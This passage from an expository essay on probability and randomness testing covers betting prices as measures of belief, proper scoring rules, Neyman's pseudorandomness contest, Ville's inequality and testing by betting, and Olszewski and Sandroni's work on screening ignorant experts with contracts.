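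The prices in the tape example are accurate but uninformative. Prices can also be wrong as measures of belief, and the oldest worry is that they reflect aversion to risk. Suppose a person with savings of $1,000 has a credence of 50% in heads, and each doubling of their wealth brings the same increase in satisfaction. They would then pay at most $382 for a ticket that pays $1,000 on heads, and a naive observer would infer a credence of 38%. To sell such a ticket, they would want at least $618. With a $1 ticket, both prices would be within about a hundredth of a cent of 50 cents.

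Gillies therefore proposes small stakes. Ramsey had considered this and objected that people can't be bothered to think about trifles. His objection applies strongly to the ten-heads ticket, since nobody would think hard about the difference between 0.1 cents and 1 cent. If the ticket pays $1,000, the two prices become 98 cents and about $10, which most people would take seriously without risking much.

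Ramsey preferred to measure stakes in utility, meaning how much a person values the outcome. In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), he went further and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Gillies thinks it is practically impossible to measure utility satisfactorily, and doubts that anyone can compare an hour's swimming with an hour's reading. An experimenter can avoid measuring utility by rewarding people with raffle entries for one fixed prize, because twice as many entries give twice the chance of winning if the draw is fair.

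Offering a bet can also change what it is supposed to measure. Berkovitz observes that people may have no opinion about an event until someone offers them a bet on it, in which case the offer creates the credence. Worse for the buyer, large stakes can change the event itself. A seller who holds a thousand tickets on ten heads has a reason to bring a two-headed coin. The parties can prevent this by tossing first, covering the results and then trading. De Finetti's remark about the unnoticed past implies that prices should be the same as before the toss, provided nobody has seen the results.

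Someone may well have seen the next bit already, and may offer a bet on it for that reason. Suppose a bettor's credence that the bit is 1 is 50%, but there is a 20% chance that the other person knows the bit. They trade a ticket that pays $1 if the bit is 1. If the other person knows the bit, they will buy when it is 1 and sell when it is 0. Otherwise, they will buy or sell at random. The probability that the bit is 1 therefore rises to 60% if the other person asks to buy, and falls to 40% if they ask to sell. The bettor should sell the ticket for no less than 60 cents and buy it for no more than 40, although neither price matches the bettor's 50% credence before the offer.

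Stock exchange dealers also quote different prices for buying and selling, as Gillies acknowledges. The chapter *Why Not Bayes* points out that the sure-loss argument also assumes that each person has, for every proposition, a single price at which they would accept either side of the bet. The buyer with prices of 40 and 60 cents has no such price but is in no danger of a sure loss. In this example an observer can still recover the 50% by taking the midpoint, but only because the two possible values of the bit are treated alike. This method would fail if the seller were more likely to know about a 1 than about a 0.

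De Finetti came to share this worry. He thought that differences in information or shrewdness between the two parties could distort the prices, and late in life he wrote that betting, strictly speaking, belongs to the theory of games. He preferred to have a person state a number between 0 and 1 and then receive a penalty proportional to the square of its distance from the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This method involves no opponent, and the person minimises the expected penalty by stating their true credence. But Berkovitz notes that a forecast about something unverifiable never incurs a penalty, so the method has the same problem as a bet and doesn't help with the ticket on fairness.

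### Is there a true probability to bet on?

De Finetti had a more basic objection to that ticket, because he denied that objective probabilities exist. On his view, a coin has a weight and a shape but no objective chance of heads. "I am 90% sure that the chance is one half" can then only be shorthand for a list of prices on sequences of heads and tails. He also agreed that probabilistic theories cannot be refuted, since "there is no possible result that would belie the theory". People could still have practical reasons to replace a theory that worked badly for them.

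Dawid is heavily influenced by de Finetti but thinks this view leaves something out. If the fair-coin model only describes a person's beliefs, an experimenter can test it by watching how the person gambles, without tossing the coin. Yet a seller who calls a box fair is making a claim about the box. Dawid agrees with de Finetti that probability is a purely theoretical term with no direct physical counterpart. But in the spirit of Popper, he also requires people to compare a model's probabilities with observed frequencies and reject the model if the two disagree badly enough.

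Dawid seems right about what the seller is claiming. His requirement can expose a box that prints too many ones, but it can't distinguish a fair box from the unknown tape, because both imply the same probabilities for every printout. De Finetti's position can still account for the tape. He could say that the two hypotheses express the same opinion about the bits, but that "there is a tape in the box" and "the seller has a copy" are separate claims that somebody could verify. A buyer deciding whether to rely on the box for secret keys also needs a credence in those claims, which betting prices for the bits can't provide.

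## How well do people put odds on whether a sequence is random?

People can settle a bet on which of two known sources produced a sequence if someone recorded the source, but nobody can settle a bet on exact fairness. *Pseudorandomness Contest* (2021), by Eric Neyman (not the statistician Jerzy Neyman of earlier sections), describes a contest that used bets of the first kind. In the first round, 62 people each had ten minutes to write 150 bits that would look random, using only their minds. Neyman then generated 62 more strings by computer and shuffled all 124 together.

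In the second round, entrants gave each string a probability of being computer-made. They could write programs to help, and Neyman guesses that the average entrant spent a few hours on the task. He received 27 entries, one from a team of two. Everyone knew that half the strings came from each source, so an entrant who could not tell the sources apart should have answered 50% every time.

### The quadratic scoring rule

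Neyman scored the answers with a rescaled version of de Finetti's squared penalty. If an entrant gives a string probability p of being computer-made, the score is

- 1 − 4(1 − p)² if the computer made it
- 1 − 4p² if a person made it.

Under the rules of *pseudorandomness contest round 2*, an answer of 50% scores 0 whether or not the string is random. A correct answer of 0% or 100% scores 1, the highest possible score on a string, and a wrong one scores −3, the lowest.

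An entrant who is 70% confident in an answer scores 0.64 if it is right and −0.96 if it is wrong. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the entrant averages 0.7 × 0.64 − 0.3 × 0.96 = 0.16 per string, or about 20 points over the contest.

Now suppose the entrant is still right 70% of the time but claims 90%. A right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one −2.24, so the average is 0.7 × 0.96 − 0.3 × 2.24 = 0. This entrant can tell the strings apart fairly well but earns no more than someone who can't tell them apart at all.

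In general, if an entrant claims p and the true frequency is q, the average score is

4[(q − ½)² − (p − q)²].

The second term disappears when p equals q, so entrants maximise their expected score by stating their true credence, which makes this a *proper scoring rule*. The formula also shows that an answer earns points on average only if it is closer to the truth than 50% is. In the example, an answer of 90% earns no points on average, because 90% and 50% are equally far from 70%.

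### Everyone claimed too much

*Pseudorandomness contest*, by Neyman (writing as UnexpectedValues), reports an average total score of −5.5 and a median of −1.4. Fourteen of the 27 entries scored below zero, so their entrants would have done better to answer 50% for every string. The winning team, Scy Yoon and William Ehlhardt, scored 28.5, and Ben Edelman came second with 25.8. An entrant with the same well-calibrated confidence on every string would need to be right about 74% of the time to score 28.5.

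Each entrant's answers also imply an expected score. Someone who says 70% and means it expects 0.16 points from that string, and Neyman added up these expectations for each entry. Every entrant scored less than their answers implied, and everyone whose answers implied more than 50 points finished below zero. An implied total of 50 points corresponds to about 82% confidence on every string.

Neyman then worked out how far each entrant should have moved all their answers towards 50%. The average was 47% of the way, which would turn an answer of 90% into about 71%. The figure was 7% for Edelman, 19% for the winners and 82% for the most overconfident entrant. Under this rule, an entrant's total score is negative exactly when their best adjustment is more than halfway to 50%.

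Cautious answers were not enough to win, though. The entrant with the second-best calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often they are right) answered 50% for 114 strings, 10% for six and 0% for four. Nine of the ten suspicions were right, but the entry scored only 6.6 points and came tenth.

The winners were less well calibrated than Edelman but better at spotting human strings. They gave 0% to three strings that the computer had made and lost nine points as a result. They would have scored minus infinity under a logarithmic rule, where the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Neyman calculated that Edelman would have narrowly won under that rule even if zeros counted as 1%.

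Averaging the entries would have worked surprisingly well. A commenter found that submitting the mean answer for each string would have scored 19.5, level with fourth place. The mean would still have scored 14.5 if everyone who scored 10 or more were left out. People made different mistakes, and averaging also pulled their extreme answers towards 50%.

### What gave the human strings away

The length of the runs was the most useful clue. *Making Heads and Tails of Generation Loss* (Renelle, Budgett and Chernoff) describes a 1963 classroom exercise in which half the children tossed a coin 200 times and the other half invented their results. The teacher Varga usually identified the real tosses by picking the slips with runs longer than five. A fair coin produces such a run in about 96% of sets of 200, but most of the children who invented their results were afraid to write a run longer than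 four.

Ten of the 62 human strings in Neyman's contest had no run of five or more. Only about 0.5% of 150-bit strings from a fair source lack such a run, so its absence favours a human author by more than 30 to 1. A run of five or more is much weaker evidence for a computer, because it occurs in 99.5% of fair strings and 84% of the human ones. Seeing one would raise a 50% probability that the string is computer-made to only 54%.

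High confidence that a string was computer-made was hard to justify. Suppose an entrant recognises half the human strings with certainty but cannot distinguish the other 31 from the 62 computer-made ones. The entrant should then give each of those 93 strings a 67% chance of being computer-made. In most of the best entries, the highest probability was between 60% and 80%. Edelman's answers went as high as 88% and were well calibrated, but Neyman remained confused about how a string could look that random.

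Forgers avoid long runs because people expect a random sequence to switch more often than it does. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, had AI agents run experiments in which 359 people saw pairs of coin sequences and chose the one that looked more random. About 66% of the time, they chose sequences with more switches than chance would give, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

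People have trouble imitating a coin even when their pay depends on it. For *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk wrote strings of eight coin flips. They were told they would be paid only if an algorithm could not confidently identify their flips as human-made. Taken together, their strings still differed from a fair coin's by far more than chance could explain. In the contest, some forgers were easy to catch, but the most successful, Jenny Kaufmann, wrote a string that entrants gave an average 69.4% chance of being computer-made, with better entrants counting more toward the average.

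Some forgers started with a decent source of randomness but spoiled it when they converted it into bits. One went through a series of letters and wrote 0 whenever a letter came later in the alphabet than the one before. Four zeros in a row require five letters in alphabetical order, so the fifth letter is probably near the end of the alphabet. If the letters are evenly spread, the chance of another zero is then about 1/6 instead of 1/2. The resulting string had no run longer than four.

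Many entrants looked at the average run length, but Yoon and Ehlhardt also calculated the standard deviation of the run lengths. They plotted both numbers for the 124 strings and for a large number of new computer-made ones, then classified strings that fell far from the computer-made ones as human. A fair source gives runs with an average length of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. A forger who writes runs of one, two and three equally often gets the average right, but the standard deviation is only 0.8. The method caught two strings whose run lengths varied too little and two whose run lengths varied too much, which the other entrants had generally missed.

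The third-place entrant, simon, scored 21.0. He later calculated that he would have scored 18.4 using only the number of runs, and −1.8 using only the number of ones.

Checking run lengths could not catch every forgery. Two forgers took long stretches of the digits of π and wrote down whether each digit was odd or even. Unlike the winners, Edelman thought to look for this and gave both strings a low probability of being random.

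### Is the task or the person at fault?

Some of the difficulty would remain even for someone with no misconceptions about randomness. In *Why Are People Bad at Detecting Randomness?*, Williams and Griffiths asked 40 students whether sequences of 40 tosses came from a fair coin or from one with an unknown bias. Tosses of a fair coin give only weak evidence against an unknown bias, as an earlier section explained. Another 40 students had to tell a coin with a 30% chance of heads from one with a 70% chance, and did much better.

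A third group of 40 answered this second question, but Williams and Griffiths chose sequences that gave them evidence as weak as the first group's. The advantage disappeared, even though this group didn't have to think about randomness. Bialek similarly suggests that people may see order in random sequences partly because such sequences look biased under plausible models of a drifting bias.

In the first group, the share of students who answered "biased" closely tracked the probability given by Bayes' rule, with a correlation of 0.94. These students only had to choose an answer, while Neyman's entrants had to say how sure they were, so this result is not directly comparable with the contest results, even though it sounds much better. Entrants with weak evidence should have given an answer like 60% rather than 90%.

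### String 121

By chance, the computer produced a string (number 121) with 56 zeros and 94 ones. The expected number of zeros is 75 and the standard deviation is 6.1, so this string was 3.1 standard deviations below the expected number. Entrants gave it a near-zero probability of being random, and Neyman thought they were justified. Those who answered exactly 0% lost three points.

A commenter objected that the entrants had not applied Bayes' rule. A fair source produces an imbalance at least this large in about 1 in 400 strings, but the entrants also needed to consider how often a forger would. None of the 62 human strings was this lopsided, though four had 57, 58, 59 and 60 of the rarer digit, respectively. The commenter guessed from this that between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 forgers would produce such a string.

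| Rate among forgers | Odds for "human" | Credence in "computer-made" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 8 to 1 | 11% | −2.2 |
| 1 in 200 | 2 to 1 | 33% | −0.8 |

The commenter is right about the method, but the numbers are less certain because they extend a trend from four strings and the entrants did not know which strings were human. The true figure could also be higher than 33%. Williams and Griffiths note that people who invent sequences make the numbers of heads and tails too equal. If only one forger in 1,000 would produce a string as lopsided as string 121, the imbalance would favour the computer by 2.5 to 1. The string also contains more than a dozen ones in a row, which most forgers would avoid.

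Another entrant described the underlying problem, which the buyer shares. They could calculate how probable a statistic was for a random string, but had no idea what probability to give it for a forged one.

Entrants were also a little unlucky. String 122 was even more lopsided, with only 53 zeros. A batch of 62 fair strings contains one that extreme only about 2% of the time. Neyman says the three best-calibrated entries would have been essentially correct without these two strings. All the others would still have been overconfident.

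### Prizes and forgers

The entrants may not have believed everything they claimed. Neyman let the winners direct $150 to a charity, the runner-up $75 and the next three $25 each. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* why such prizes can remove the incentive to be honest that a proper scoring rule provides. Suppose two forecasters believe an event has probabilities of 80% and 90%, and only the higher scorer wins. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she claims 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

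At least one entrant admitted to deliberately overclaiming, preferring a small chance of first place to a better expected score. Neyman replied that the top three finishers were among the four best calibrated, and that deliberate overclaiming is a bad strategy with so many strings. Other entrants may have tried it anyway, so some of the 47% may reflect gambling for a prize instead of mistaken belief. Paying every entrant in proportion to their score would have removed the incentive. The entrants were also a small group of volunteers who enjoyed this sort of puzzle, so the average is weak evidence of how overconfident other people would be.

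The entrants knew that every string not made by the computer came from a person trying to look random, so they could look for human habits such as avoiding long runs. A buyer of a random generator has to consider faulty circuits, which need not avoid long runs. *Distinguishing Between Random and Nonrandom Events* (Lopes and Oden, 1987) tested whether people could tell random strings from those made by processes that repeated or switched too often. People were worse at detecting the strings that switched too often, because they took frequent switching as a sign of randomness. Instructions or feedback improved their performance, but even statistically sophisticated people showed a similar pattern.

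The contest also counted any computer-made string as random, though the computer quite possibly used a pseudorandom generator. An entrant who gave such a string a 100% chance of being computer-made would have earned a full point, even if someone who knew the seed could have predicted every bit.

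## Can a gambler's winnings count as evidence against fairness?

The entrants in the contest judged finished strings. A buyer who can watch the box at work can instead bet on each bit before the box prints it. Each bet is settled as soon as the bit appears, unlike a bet on fairness itself, which nobody can settle. Someone who keeps making money at a fair coin's odds has reason to doubt that those odds are right. The French mathematician Jean Ville developed this idea in his 1939 thesis, and statisticians now call it *testing by betting*.

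### The rules of the game

The gambler starts with $1. Before each toss, she splits all her money between heads and tails in any proportion. The money on the winning side doubles, and she loses the rest. *Conditional normality and finite-state dimensions revisited* (2024) describes the game this way and points out that a gambler who always splits her money equally keeps what she started with. If she puts 60 cents on heads and 40 cents on tails, she ends up with $1.20 after heads or 80 cents after tails, just as if she had bet 20% of her money on heads at even odds. She can change the split based on earlier tosses or sit out a toss, but she can't borrow.

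If the coin is fair, a gambler who stakes a fraction f of her money is equally likely to multiply it by 1 + f or 1 − f, which average 1. So her expected wealth after any number of tosses is still $1, however she bets. Statisticians call her changing wealth a *test martingale*. Her wealth when she stops is an *e-value*, which Ramdas and Wang (2025) define in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* as a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis, as small p-values are.

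A gambler's winnings count as evidence against fairness only if she cannot borrow. With unlimited credit, she could stake $19 on heads and double the stake after every loss. The first head would put her $19 ahead, and a fair coin is practically certain to produce one eventually.

### Ville's inequality

If she can't borrow, the probability that betting on a fair coin ever turns her $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose she stops betting as soon as she has $20 or more. Stopping early is a strategy like any other, so her expected wealth after 1,000 tosses is still $1. Let p be the probability that she has reached $20 by then. Those cases contribute at least 20p dollars to her expected wealth, and the other cases can't reduce it because her wealth is never negative. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most 5%. The same argument works for any number of tosses, so the limit also applies to her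 chance of ever reaching $20.

The same reasoning shows that the probability of reaching c dollars is at most 1/c, which is *Ville's inequality*. This bound can't be lowered in general. A gambler could stake everything she has each time, or just enough to reach $20 if that is less. She ends up with either $20 or nothing, and since her expected wealth is $1, she reaches $20 exactly 5% of the time.

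A buyer who wants a yes-or-no answer can therefore reject fairness when the gambler reaches $20, and will wrongly reject a fair coin at most 5% of the time. The amount is also evidence against fairness without a threshold. *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024) remarks that we would be quite impressed by someone who multiplied their money by 16 at a casino.

### A gambler who always backs heads

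If the gambler stakes 20% of her money on heads at every toss, each head multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and each tail by 0.8, so the order of the tosses doesn't affect the final amount.

| Heads in 1,000 tosses | $1 becomes |
|---|---|
| 500 | about a billionth of a dollar |
| 550 | 87 cents |
| 561 | $75 |
| 600 | $560 million |

With the 561 heads from earlier sections, the gambler has multiplied her money by 75. If the coin were fair, her chance of ever reaching that multiple would be at most 1 in 75, or 1.3%.

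With exactly 500 heads, she loses almost everything, because each pair of one head and one tail multiplies her wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and there are 500 such pairs. She needs slightly more than 55% heads to break even. Her expected wealth with a fair coin is still $1, because the coin very occasionally gives around 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, and the enormous winnings in those cases balance the near-certain loss.

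### Choosing a strategy means choosing a rival

The figure of 75 appeared earlier as the factor by which 561 heads favour a 60% coin over a fair one. A head has probability 0.6 with the 60% coin and 0.5 with the fair coin, a ratio of 1.2. For a tail, the ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Her wealth therefore always equals the Bayes factor for these two coins, which statisticians also call a *likelihood ratio*.

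The same is true of any strategy. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of her money on heads is betting as if heads had a chance of (1 + f)/2. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, conclude that choosing a test martingale amounts to choosing an alternative hypothesis. The alternative can involve dependence between tosses. A gambler who suspects that the box alternates could stake 20% on a switch each time. If she is right, she will have $22 after 18 bits, while the gambler who always backs heads loses 4% of her money every two bits.

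If the coin really has a 60% chance of heads, a gambler who wants the highest possible *expected* wealth should stake everything on every toss. But she would go bankrupt at the first tail and couldn't benefit from any later evidence. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it. They prefer to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, a criterion popularised by John Kelly in 1956, because it gives the fastest long-run growth. For a 60% coin, the best stake is then 20% of her wealth, which makes her money grow by about 2% per toss. She would typically need about 150 tosses to reach $20.

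A gambler can also lose if she is right about the direction of a bias but wrong about its size. Staking half her money on heads at every toss is ideal for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, but it loses money unless at least 63% of tosses are heads. After 561 heads in 1,000 tosses, she would have far less than a trillionth of a cent.

Someone with only a vague suspicion can divide the first dollar among many strategies and add up the results. If she spreads it evenly over all possible biases, 561 heads leave her with $68, which is the earlier Bayes factor for the uniform rival. She can get the same result with one bet per toss. After n tosses, she divides the lead of heads or tails by n + 2 and stakes that fraction of her money on the side that is ahead. After 60 heads and 40 tails, she would stake 20/102, or about 20%, on heads. She makes slightly less than the gambler who always backed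 heads, but she would have made just as much from 561 tails, and 500 heads would still have left her with 4 cents.

The arithmetic is the same as for Bayes factors, but the gambler doesn't have to believe in the rival hypothesis. She has no starting credence, and her $75 is just the result of a bet. Ramdas and colleagues say the way she divides her money needn't represent anyone's beliefs. However, this simple match with Bayes factors no longer holds when the null hypothesis covers several possibilities.

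### Stopping and continuing at will

An ordinary p-value depends on when the tester planned to stop. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a scientist who receives the record 11011111, with 1 for heads, without being told how it was produced. If the plan was to toss eight times, the probability of seven or more heads is 0.035. If the plan was to continue until there were five heads in a row, the probability of finishing within eight tosses is 0.078. At the usual 5% level, the same tosses lead to rejection under the first plan but not under the second. The gambler who stakes 20% on heads has $2.87 under either plan.

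People often don't plan in advance how much data to collect. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. One researcher who had done this recalled that it "did not seem like p-hacking", only like a way to save money. As an earlier section showed, a buyer who keeps repeating a test designed for a fixed number of tosses will eventually reject a fair coin. Ville's inequality covers every moment the gambler might stop, so she can check her results as often as she likes.

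Someone else can also continue her test. Suppose she stops with $5, which is interesting but inconclusive, and a second buyer starts again with a fresh dollar and new tosses. If the second buyer finishes with $6, their combined result is 5 × 6 = 30, as if the second buyer had started with her $5. Multiplying the results is valid even though the second experiment took place only because the first looked promising.

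P-values can't be multiplied like this. If two independent tests each give a p-value of 0.2, the product is 0.04, but tests of two fair coins would give a product that small about 17% of the time. Combining p-values properly is even harder if the first result influenced whether anyone did the second test.

### What this freedom costs

The p-value for 561 heads in 1,000 tosses was about 0.00013, which looks like much stronger evidence than winning $75. Ramdas and Wang explain the difference by turning the p-value into a bet. In this bet, a seller offers a $1 ticket for every threshold r, and each ticket pays 1/r dollars if the p-value is r or lower. A buyer who had picked a threshold of 0.00013 would have won about $7,700, but nobody would have known to pick it beforehand. Reporting the p-value is like claiming the winnings from the best ticket in hindsight, so the p-value and the $75 are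 not on the same scale.

Even so, the gambler needs a more lopsided result to reject fairness than an ordinary test does. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) compares a 1% test, which fixes the number of tosses in advance, with a gambler who spreads her money over all biases and needs $100 to reject. For 1,000 tosses, the ordinary test rejects fairness at 542 heads or more, while the gambler needs 563. So 561 heads would be enough for the ordinary test but not for her, unless she had reached $100 earlier. Shafer and colleagues find that, from 100 to 10,000 tosses, the range of counts that do not lead to rejection is less than twice as wide for the gambler as for the ordinary test. The ratio keeps growing after that, but very slowly.

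A buyer who knows exactly what to look for, and when, can avoid this cost. Ann's rule of rejecting fairness after 15 heads in 15 tosses amounts to staking everything on heads each time, which turns $1 into $32,768 if every toss lands heads. The gambler who stakes 20% on heads each time would have only $15. But if one of the 15 tosses is a tail, Ann has nothing, while the cautious gambler still has $10 and can continue.

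### A fortune won and lost

A gambler can lose her winnings, so it matters whether she reports what she has now or the most she ever had. Shafer and colleagues simulated 10,000 tosses of a coin with a 63% chance of heads, and a gambler who bet as if the chance were 75%. Her initial $1 grew to $7.3 × 10¹⁵ at one point, but she finished with $2.20. Anyone who looked only at her final wealth would have missed overwhelming evidence against fairness.

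Reporting the peak exaggerates the evidence, because nobody knows at the time that it is the peak. But one divided by the peak is a valid p-value, by Ville's inequality. Shafer and colleagues also show that the gambler can in effect insure her winnings, for instance with a strategy that always keeps at least 0.1 × peak^0.9. In their simulation, this rule guarantees $1.9 × 10¹³ at the end. The discount matters more for modest winnings. If only a peak of $75 is reported, the rule reduces it to about $4.90.

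The same simulation shows why winning a bet against fairness doesn't prove the rival hypothesis. After about 7,000 tosses, the gambler's wealth had fallen to around 10⁻¹⁵ dollars, so the tosses favoured a fair coin over a 75% coin by about 10¹⁵ to 1. Someone who could choose when to stop could therefore have found overwhelming evidence against either hypothesis. Both rejections would have been correct, since the true chance was 63%. Shafer and colleagues conclude that it is legitimate to keep collecting data until a hypothesis is disproved, but not to treat this as proof of the alternative unless we know that one of the two is true.

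A gambler can stop betting at any time but must report the result, win or lose. As with the run of 15 heads, the 5% limit doesn't apply if the buyer hears only from gamblers who reached $20. The same problem arises if 100 gamblers try different strategies on one box and only the richest reports. The right measure is their average wealth, so if the other 99 have lost everything, the winner needs $2,000 to match one gambler with $20, which is the same factor of 100 that a Bonferroni correction would apply.

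### Bets on generators

People who test generators still mostly use p-values. The review *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), for example, says a sequence is regarded as random when the tests don't provide enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis. The betting method has been used more in neighbouring areas. *The Price of Peeking* (2026) uses it to look for information leaking from cryptographic hardware through electromagnetic signals.

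*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) uses bets to detect a hidden pseudorandom sequence. Some language models can watermark their text by using numbers computed from a secret key to help choose each word. The word probabilities stay the same when averaged over those numbers. A detector with the key can recompute the number attached to each chosen word. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in ordinary text but tend to be higher in watermarked text. The detector therefore bets on high numbers, which it couldn't do without the key, and can stop as soon as it has won enough.

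A related method can give evidence in a generator's favor. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) describes a public source of random numbers based on measurements that NIST made on entangled particles. The procedure runs 15 million trials in about a minute and multiplies one factor from each, much as a gambler's wealth compounds from bet to bet. A large enough product certifies that the measurements contain at least a certain amount of unpredictability. This conclusion depends on a physical model of the experiment, so the buyer couldn't reach it from a printout alone.

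### Matching pennies

So far, nobody with a stake in the bet has chosen the coin's results. In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose 0 or 1 and reveal their choices at the same time. Alice wins Bob's penny if they match, and Bob wins hers if they don't. A player who favours one number gives the other a way to profit, so the safe strategy for both is to play 0 and 1 at random with equal probability. Neither can then do better by changing strategy, so this pair of strategies is the game's *equilibrium*.

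*Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) points out a gap in this standard account. If Alice tosses a coin, Bob loses nothing on average by playing 010101... forever. He has a reason to play randomly only if Alice watches for patterns and exploits them. Noticing every opportunity to win can be arbitrarily hard, even though avoiding a loss is easy.

If Alice counts pairs of moves, she will notice the alternation. Bob can then alternate in the odd-numbered rounds and toss a coin in the even-numbered ones, which makes all four pairs equally common. If Alice discovers this, she can win every odd-numbered round and break even on the rest, for a profit of about 50 pennies per 100 rounds. She could win every round against the counting sequence from the first section once she recognised it.

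Game theorists usually take randomness for granted and use it to describe the equilibrium. Pavlovic and colleagues turn this around and use the equilibrium to define randomness. On their account, a sequence is random if it can occur as equilibrium play, meaning that it passes every test the opponent can carry out. If the opponent can run any possible program, this matches the earlier definition of randomness as incompressibility. Weaker opponents give weaker kinds of randomness. A gambler with a fixed, limited memory can't keep getting richer by betting on the counting sequence, however cleverly she plays, because she eventually loses track of the count. For her, the sequence is effectively random. (A later section considers opponents with limited computing time.)

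This account suits the buyer because it makes clear that randomness depends on who is betting. But the number of pennies won is a poor measure of evidence. Pavlovic and colleagues put no limit on either player's losses, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. Even if Bob tosses a fair coin, Alice will be 100 pennies ahead at some point with probability 1. To measure the evidence against Bob's coin, she should start with a fixed sum and never risk more than she has left.

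### When nobody gets rich

The gambler who backed heads and had about a billionth of a dollar left after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses has strong evidence that the coin does not have a 60% chance of heads. But her loss doesn't show that the coin is fair, because it is evidence only against the kind of unfairness she bet on. A box that alternates heads and tails would have caused the same loss.

Trying every strategy that a computer could carry out would not be enough either, even with an infinite sequence. Ville proved that if a fair coin has probability zero of producing any sequence in some set, there is a strategy that wins unlimited money on every sequence in that set, but there may be no program that can follow it. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, proved that some infinite sequences fail one particular statistical test, which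 a fair coin passes with probability 1, although no computable betting strategy can win unlimited money on them. This is true even if the gambler can look at the bits in any order and choose which one to bet on next.

Liu and Meng's construction uses hidden rules about groups of bits. A simple rule would be that three particular bits always contain an even number of ones. Any two of these bits look like fair tosses, but together they determine the third. A gambler who knew the three positions could look at two of the bits without betting and then stake everything on the last. To profit, she has to identify the group before she sees its last bit. A tester who already has all the bits can check a huge number of possible rules without knowing in advance which ones apply. They arranged the rules so that the tester always finds enough of them, but no computable gambler finds enough in time.

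The buyer's main worry is that someone with the seed of a good pseudorandom generator could turn $1 into more than $1 million by betting on 20 bits, while a gambler without the seed may make no money with any strategy she can think of.

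## Can payments separate a seller who knows the generator from one who is guessing?

A buyer who can't find a winning bet against the box could instead ask the seller to risk money on it. A seller who knows how the generator behaves should be willing to pay a fine if it behaves otherwise, but one who is guessing should not. The economists Olszewski and Sandroni examined this idea in their 2008 working paper *Falsifiability* and reached the same main conclusions in the version published in 2011.

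In one model, Alice wants to know the probabilities of some future events. Bob says he knows them, but he may know nothing. Alice follows Popper and pays only for a theory that declares some events impossible. If one of those events happens, Bob pays a fine.

### Ten colours in an urn

In the simplest example, Alice draws one ball from an urn, with ten possible colours. Bob gets $1 for naming a colour that he says can't come up, and pays $8 if it does. An informed Bob has seen inside the urn and names the rarest colour. That colour makes up at most a tenth of the balls, so he expects to gain at least $1 − $8/10 = $0.20.

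Suppose Bob has no idea what the urn contains. Olszewski and Sandroni assume that he is so pessimistic that he judges every plan by its average result in the worst possible case. If he names red, the worst case is that all the balls are red and he loses $7, so he seems likely to reject Alice's offer.

But he can pick the colour at random. Whatever the urn holds, the probability that he names the colour of Alice's ball is then 1/10, so he also expects to gain 20 cents, and he accepts.

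A larger fine doesn't solve Alice's problem. With a $12 fine, an ignorant Bob would expect to lose 20 cents and would refuse, but so would an informed Bob who had seen ten equally common colours. Demanding a bolder theory doesn't help either. If Bob has to rule out three colours, an informed Bob's risk can be as high as 3/10, and an ignorant Bob can get the same risk by choosing three at random.

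### Unlimited data and unlimited fines

One ball is not much evidence, so in the full model Alice can collect data forever and set the fine as high as she likes. A theory is a rule that gives the probabilities for the next outcome after any sequence of past outcomes. Alice accepts it only if, after every such sequence, it gives some finite continuation zero probability, so that further data could always refute it.

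Bob can still make a refutation very unlikely. If the data are bits, he can divide the future output into blocks of 20 bits, 21 bits, 22 bits and so on, and pick one string at random for each block. His theory is that the box will never print the chosen string in its block, and that all other strings are equally likely. Whatever the box prints, the first block matches his string with probability 2⁻²⁰, the second with probability 2⁻²¹, and so on, so the chance that any block ever matches is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1 in 524,000. With a reward of $1 and a fine of $100,000, he expects to gain about 81 cents. If Alice sets a higher fine, he can start with longer blocks.

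Bob draws his strings once, before the first bit, and the bits must not depend on what he drew. Otherwise, someone could read his theory and then choose data with the forbidden string in the first block.

The timing of Bob's worst-case reasoning also matters. Once he has drawn one of the ten colours, he holds a particular theory whose worst case is again a loss of $7, so he would withdraw if he reconsidered then. In the model, he judges the whole plan before the draw. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) defend this in *Contracts and uncertainty* by arguing that a random choice adds risk but no new uncertainty, because Bob knows the odds of his own draw.

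### Paying for success or fining failure

Alice doesn't have to insist on impossible events. In a *verification contract*, Bob may pay at the start, but after that he only receives money, and does so when the data support his theory. In a *refutation contract*, Alice may pay at the start, but after that only Bob pays, and does so when the data count against his theory.

Olszewski and Sandroni prove that verification contracts can't screen out the ignorant, under some technical conditions, including that payments far in the future are small. If an informed Bob would accept a contract whatever the true probabilities were, an ignorant Bob will accept it too. The proof uses a game between Bob and Nature. If Nature had to choose the probabilities first, Bob could announce them and do as well as an informed expert. The minmax theorem then guarantees that Bob can pick his theory at random in a way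 that gives him no expected loss, whatever Nature does.

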